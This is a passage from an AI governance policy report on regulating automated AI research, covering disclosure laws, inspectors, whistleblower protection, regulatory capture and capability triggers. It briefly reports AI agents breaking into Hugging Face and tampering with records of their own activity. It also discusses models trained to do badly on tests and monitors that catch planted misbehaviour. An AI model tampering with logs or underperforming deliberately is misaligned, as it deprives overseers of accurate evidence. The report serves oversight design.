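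Their distrust of the probabilities is reasonable, since every input to the formula is a guess. But a minister who rejects the formula still has to decide, and an adviser can use it in reverse to show what probability a decision implies. Refusing a measure that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50 makes sense only if the claim has less than a 2% chance of being true. The minister may find that estimate harder to defend than a general doubt about forecasts.

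Governments can avoid acting by demanding more evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when appeals to evidence-based policy helped delay regulation and protect industries. They want the first AI rules to help people identify and study the risks, and find that seven jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, could do much more to meet that goal.

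Tobacco is an imperfect comparison because cigarette companies denied the danger of their product, whereas several AI developers warn of it. A company can, however, warn about AI in general and still demand proof before it accepts any particular rule. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings were right. Someone who started from the missile gap, a false alarm, would draw the opposite lesson about waiting for evidence. Neither objection undermines their main proposal, because rules that produce evidence are useful whether or not the evidence confirms the danger.

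The researchers who defend evidence-based policy want something similar. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should base AI rules on evidence and use policy to produce more of it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who examine models in good faith. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, as did Dawn Song, who also signed the call for urgent preparation by Chan and colleagues. People with very different expectations about AI can evidently agree on measures that reveal more about it. They are more likely to disagree about what a government should do before the evidence arrives, especially about measures as costly as a halt.

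In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call this choice between two errors the "evidence dilemma". The report's first edition, in January 2025, mentioned two approaches that might ease it. A government or company can agree in advance to take certain steps when specified evidence appears, or developers can be required to show that a model is safe before they release it. The second approach gives companies a strong reason to produce evidence, because they can't release a model without it. But nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe, so a strict requirement could amount to a halt, and an adviser should weigh its disadvantages accordingly.

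Chan and colleagues make the fullest case for urgency. They argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and implement them as evidence appears. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion went further, arguing that uncertainty itself strengthens the case for early planning.

The argument by Chan and colleagues for urgency holds for planning, which costs little and takes time. But for expensive measures, uncertainty can be a reason to wait if a good test is on its way. Their proposals range from rehearsing emergencies to limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and urgency does not justify all of them equally. A ministry could accept the case for rehearsals on today's evidence but require a much higher probability that more powerful AI is imminent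 before imposing the limits.

The downsides of preparing a measure are also smaller than those of using it, but they still exist. A power to suspend AI research would need staff, a budget and legal authority, and a later government might use it against a company that had merely displeased it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this danger. The possibility of misuse counts as a downside of preparing the power, even if the government that creates it never intends to use it.

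## Matching the response to the evidence

A government can write to a developer and ask for data right away, at almost no cost. Stopping the developer from building stronger models would cost far more and would probably need a new law. The table lists these and four other responses roughly in order of cost.

| Response | Cost if the claim is false | How easily a government can undo it | Evidence it needs |
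|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for data | A few officials' time | Completely | A claim clear enough to check |
| Require regular reports | Paperwork and a risk of leaks | Easily, except for data that have leaked | A small chance that the claim is true |
| Fund testing | A laboratory's budget | Easy to close, slow to rebuild | A small chance, since tests also help against hacking |
| Require outside assessment | Company staff's time, perhaps some delay | Fairly easily | Signs that companies' own figures leave out important facts |
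| Prepare emergency powers | Little money, but a danger of misuse | Easily on paper, less so once officials rely on them | A plausible route from faster research to serious harm |
| Limit development | Delayed benefits and perhaps a lost lead | Only partly | Strong independent evidence of both speed and danger |

A government needs little confidence in a developer's claim to justify inexpensive responses, and it can start several at once. It can also draft emergency powers before it has enough evidence to use them.

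Asking companies for figures is a good start because it shows officials which figures exist. But unless a law requires answers, a company can stop giving them once they become awkward.

### What developers already have to disclose

The main American law is California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53). Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are, roughly, risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers must also report serious incidents and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

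New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The state's financial regulator will enforce the law and can write more detailed rules under it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois has passed a similar law, which American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

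The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for the most powerful ones. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. Developers that do not sign it must show compliance another way.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
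| Threshold | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Stricter rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Reports on internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Confidential risk summaries every three months | A high-level safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
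| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| False statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith | A similar ban | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million per violation in California. Bad publicity might hurt it more than the fine.

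To protect trade secrets and security, California lets developers redact what they publish. They must explain each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. An investigator could therefore find out later whether a company had redacted a trade secret or just something embarrassing.

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the main changes, including new enforcement powers for the European AI Office and later dates for the rules on high-risk systems. A briefing based on a 2025 summary may therefore give the wrong dates.

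### Where the laws miss automated research

A developer could obey all these laws without telling anyone how much AI has sped up its research. The American laws require developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A company could let a model run experiments for six months and classify that as testing rather than extensive use.

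Officials also have no independent way to check the summaries they receive, which need not include the underlying test results. Developers decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Suppose a company improves a model's research ability by 2% every working day and considers each change too small to disclose. Over a quarter with 60 working days, that ability would more than triple.

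A regulator first has to know which developers to ask. New York requires large developers to register and to renew every two years, but California has no register. Kwon and Casper note that even New York's register will not show which models a company uses internally.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that it mostly does, because the act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use" in the EU. The act may also apply when staff in the EU use a system that runs elsewhere, or use its output. A foreign developer would have a better case for exemption if it kept both the system and its output away from its EU offices.

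The act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this covers models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the failure. The exemption would not cover a system that makes a company's chips work more efficiently, because that is product development. Many cases will fall in between, since a scientific discovery can soon end up in a product.

Even if the act does apply, European officials may learn little in time. The code requires detailed reports on a model only when it goes on the market, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. But the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so officials have good reason to ask about it.

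New York's regulator may be able to close part of the gap by defining "extensive" use in its rules. Kwon and Casper describe how a rule could depend either on what a model does, such as work the company relies on, or on a number, such as the total computing power the model has used while running. A number is easier to verify, but it might cover a model that sorts documents and miss an efficient one that designs experiments. The regulator could use the number to decide which models a company must list, and then ask what each one does.

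*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting California's law into practice, agrees that the state will need to respond to the possible full automation of AI research. It defends the law as a first step that produces evidence for later policies. That is a good reason to have such a law, but the law will produce evidence about automated research only if someone asks for the right figures.

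### Stronger proposals

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on automated research. The strictest requirements would apply to companies whose AI is among the most capable at research or exceeds a fixed level of research ability. The fixed level matters because a company that has fallen behind its rivals may still have a dangerous system.

A useful report could be short, covering how research spending is divided between staff, experiments and AI researchers, what share of research AI does, how much algorithmic efficiency has grown, and any incidents. The regulator should write the definitions so that companies' figures are comparable. The GovAI group's list of measurements also includes what AI agents have permission to do, such as whether an agent can start a training run without asking anyone. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the easier items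 to track.

Nuclear regulators go beyond written reports by placing inspectors at power plants, where they can see monitoring data in real time. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for some AI companies, and also cite the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks. A resident assessor could choose experiments at random and would notice when a new model came into use. METR did some of this work at Anthropic by invitation, whereas an inspector would have a legal right to be there.

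Access does not help if nobody acts on what the inspectors find. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but, by the Federal Reserve's own account, did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. A law that creates resident assessors should therefore specify who receives their warnings and how soon that person must respond.

Three bills in the US Congress contain versions of these ideas. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

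- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to examine developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as public use. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

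The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing automated research. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced it in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. Even if the bill had become law in December 2026, those measures would not begin until June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Congress could bring the reporting duties forward, since they need less preparation than a testing programme.

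The White House has moved faster on safety audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. But if the developers choose and pay these auditors, the auditors will have a reason to please them.

Employees may be the only people able to tell a regulator that a developer's report is false. California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. A researcher who trains models and realises that AI now does most of the team's work may not be covered. Kwon and Casper found no protection for whistleblowers in New York's law. A federal draft from June 2026 included some protection, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A better rule would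 protect anyone working for a developer, including contractors, who tells the regulator that the developer has made a false statement about its internal AI use.

Liability for misleading statements also has gaps. California's ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its own framework, so a company that exaggerated how soon AI would do its research would probably not violate it. Lying to a US federal agency is a crime, but a company can mislead without lying, as Anthropic may have done in August when it left out its uncertainty about the speed-up.

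A government could require a senior executive to sign each report and to give a central estimate and a range for every important figure. It could also require companies to send the regulator whatever they tell investors on the same subject, which would expose any company that promised rapid progress to one and denied it to the other. The options Kwon and Casper list include personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems and fines that grow with revenue. Honest forecasts that turn out wrong should stay exempt from penalties, or companies will stop making them.

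### Trade secrets, capture and favouritism

Developers can reasonably object that reports and inspectors would expose valuable secrets to rivals, hackers or foreign spies. That risk depends largely on what the government collects. For example, it needs to know whether algorithmic efficiency tripled in a year, but rarely how. Assessors can read the most sensitive records on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. California already exempts developers' confidential risk summaries from public-records requests.

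Some risk of leaks would remain, because even a spending table could help a competitor. But the secrets are already at some risk. Kwon and Casper point out that competition pushes companies to deploy internal models before securing them properly, so inspectors who also checked security might reduce the risk of theft.

Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, since developers offer to write the rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would adopt the main provisions of the state laws and override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A single national rule would be easier for companies to follow, but it would stop California from fixing the gaps in its law.

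Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic then promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leak let critics object before the bill reached Congress. Governments could routinely give critics that chance by publishing every draft bill that a company sends them.

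People also move between the two sides. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Singer and colleagues disclose all three moves, and nothing suggests that they affected the advice. Few people understand both AI and regulation, so banning such moves would leave regulators short of experts. Rotating inspectors regularly, and making them wait before working for a company they have inspected, would reduce the supply of experts less than a ban.

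Favouritism is most dangerous when one official can stop one company. The SAFE AI Act would give emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee. Congress could require a court to approve any order within two weeks. It could also require the criteria for orders to be fixed before anyone knows which company will meet them, and published so that rivals could see whether the government applied them equally.

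### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a measurable event, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated government action. Triggers make it harder for a government to delay when the evidence arrives, or to act on a frightening headline unrelated to the agreed measure. The four triggers below show how a government might write them, using illustrative numbers.

| Indicator | Threshold | Independent source | Action | Expiry |
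|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up factor | At least 3 in two quarters running, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Two assessment teams working separately | Government evaluators test each new model before the company uses it internally | 31 December 2027 |
| Research test | AI answers at least 10 of 20 unpublished research questions as well as experienced researchers, without help | A panel that grades without knowing which answers come from AI | 90-day freeze on computing power for AI researchers while assessors check safeguards | 30 June 2028 |
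| Research with little supervision | AI does at least half of a developer's research with only high-level supervision | Resident assessors who check a random sample of tasks | No further expansion until the company's monitors catch an agreed share of planted misbehaviour | 31 December 2027 |
| Loss of control | AI agents break into an outside system without any person telling them to | The national cyber agency, using the victim's records | 30-day halt to the kind of work involved, longer only with a court's approval | 31 December 2028 |

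METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, 1.9, and the company's own figure of 26% for research with little supervision are both below these thresholds. The attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026 would have set off the loss-of-control trigger. A government that finds any of these results absurd should change the threshold now, while nobody knows who will cross it next.

Repeated checks make it more likely that the speed-up trigger will go off by chance. If each quarterly estimate has a 5% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 19%. Requiring two high estimates in a row cuts this to less than 1%, provided the errors are independent. However, this adds a three-month delay, and the second estimate gives no protection if both teams use the same faulty method.

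A company could keep its factor low by leaving its best internal models out of the data, so the teams should choose from a complete list of its models. They also need to agree beforehand on which models count, because that choice greatly affected METR's result. The trigger expires early because the benchmarks behind it are becoming too easy.

Luck matters in the research test too. A system that answers 40% of such questions correctly on average has a 24% chance of getting at least 10 out of 20. Using 40 questions and a pass mark of 20 reduces that to 13%. A developer that wants to avoid the freeze might submit a weaker model or train one to do badly, so the panel should pick the model itself and compare its score with the work that the company's staff give it. Leaked questions would inflate the score, so each set should be new.

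Companies could avoid the supervision trigger by having an employee click "approve" every hour. The trigger could also fire falsely if AI took on thousands of minor tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Assessors can reduce both problems by deciding for themselves what counts as supervision and by giving more weight to tasks that affect the next model.

The loss-of-control trigger gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A shorter halt for those that report promptly would partly correct this. AI agents may also hide evidence. The Hugging Face incident involved about 1,200 agents, and Chan and colleagues report that the agents tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. Logs should therefore be stored where the agents cannot change them. A false alarm is likely if a human hacker uses a company's model and investigators mistake the attack for the model's own doing.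 The cyber agency should therefore establish who gave the instructions before the halt begins.

The table omits staff productivity because its relationship to the pace of progress is disputed. Anthropic estimates that productivity would have to rise roughly ten times further, to about 40-fold, to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, suggesting that a fivefold increase might be enough and interpreting the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold. A trigger meant to detect a doubling of progress could therefore be set at a productivity multiple of 5, 8 or 40. METR's later finding that progress had roughly doubled fits the lower numbers better.

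Predicted harm is also a poor trigger because it is harder to establish than a test result or a break-in. Anthropic's leaked draft would have let the government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The government would have had to show, before any harm occurred, that the risk existed, and the company could have disputed every step of the argument.

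A country without a frontier developer could attach milder actions to the same thresholds, such as raising the alert level for its hospitals or calling its allies together. The 22 signatories of the September call published by Finland's president proposed exploring an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not name any thresholds, and the institution would need some to decide when to convene states.

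Every trigger depends on data that a company might withhold, so the law could apply the action automatically if a developer misses the reporting deadline by more than 30 days without a good reason. Governments should also keep the power to act when no trigger has been met, as long as they explain why in writing, because a list of triggers drawn up in 2026 will not cover every danger that appears in 2028.
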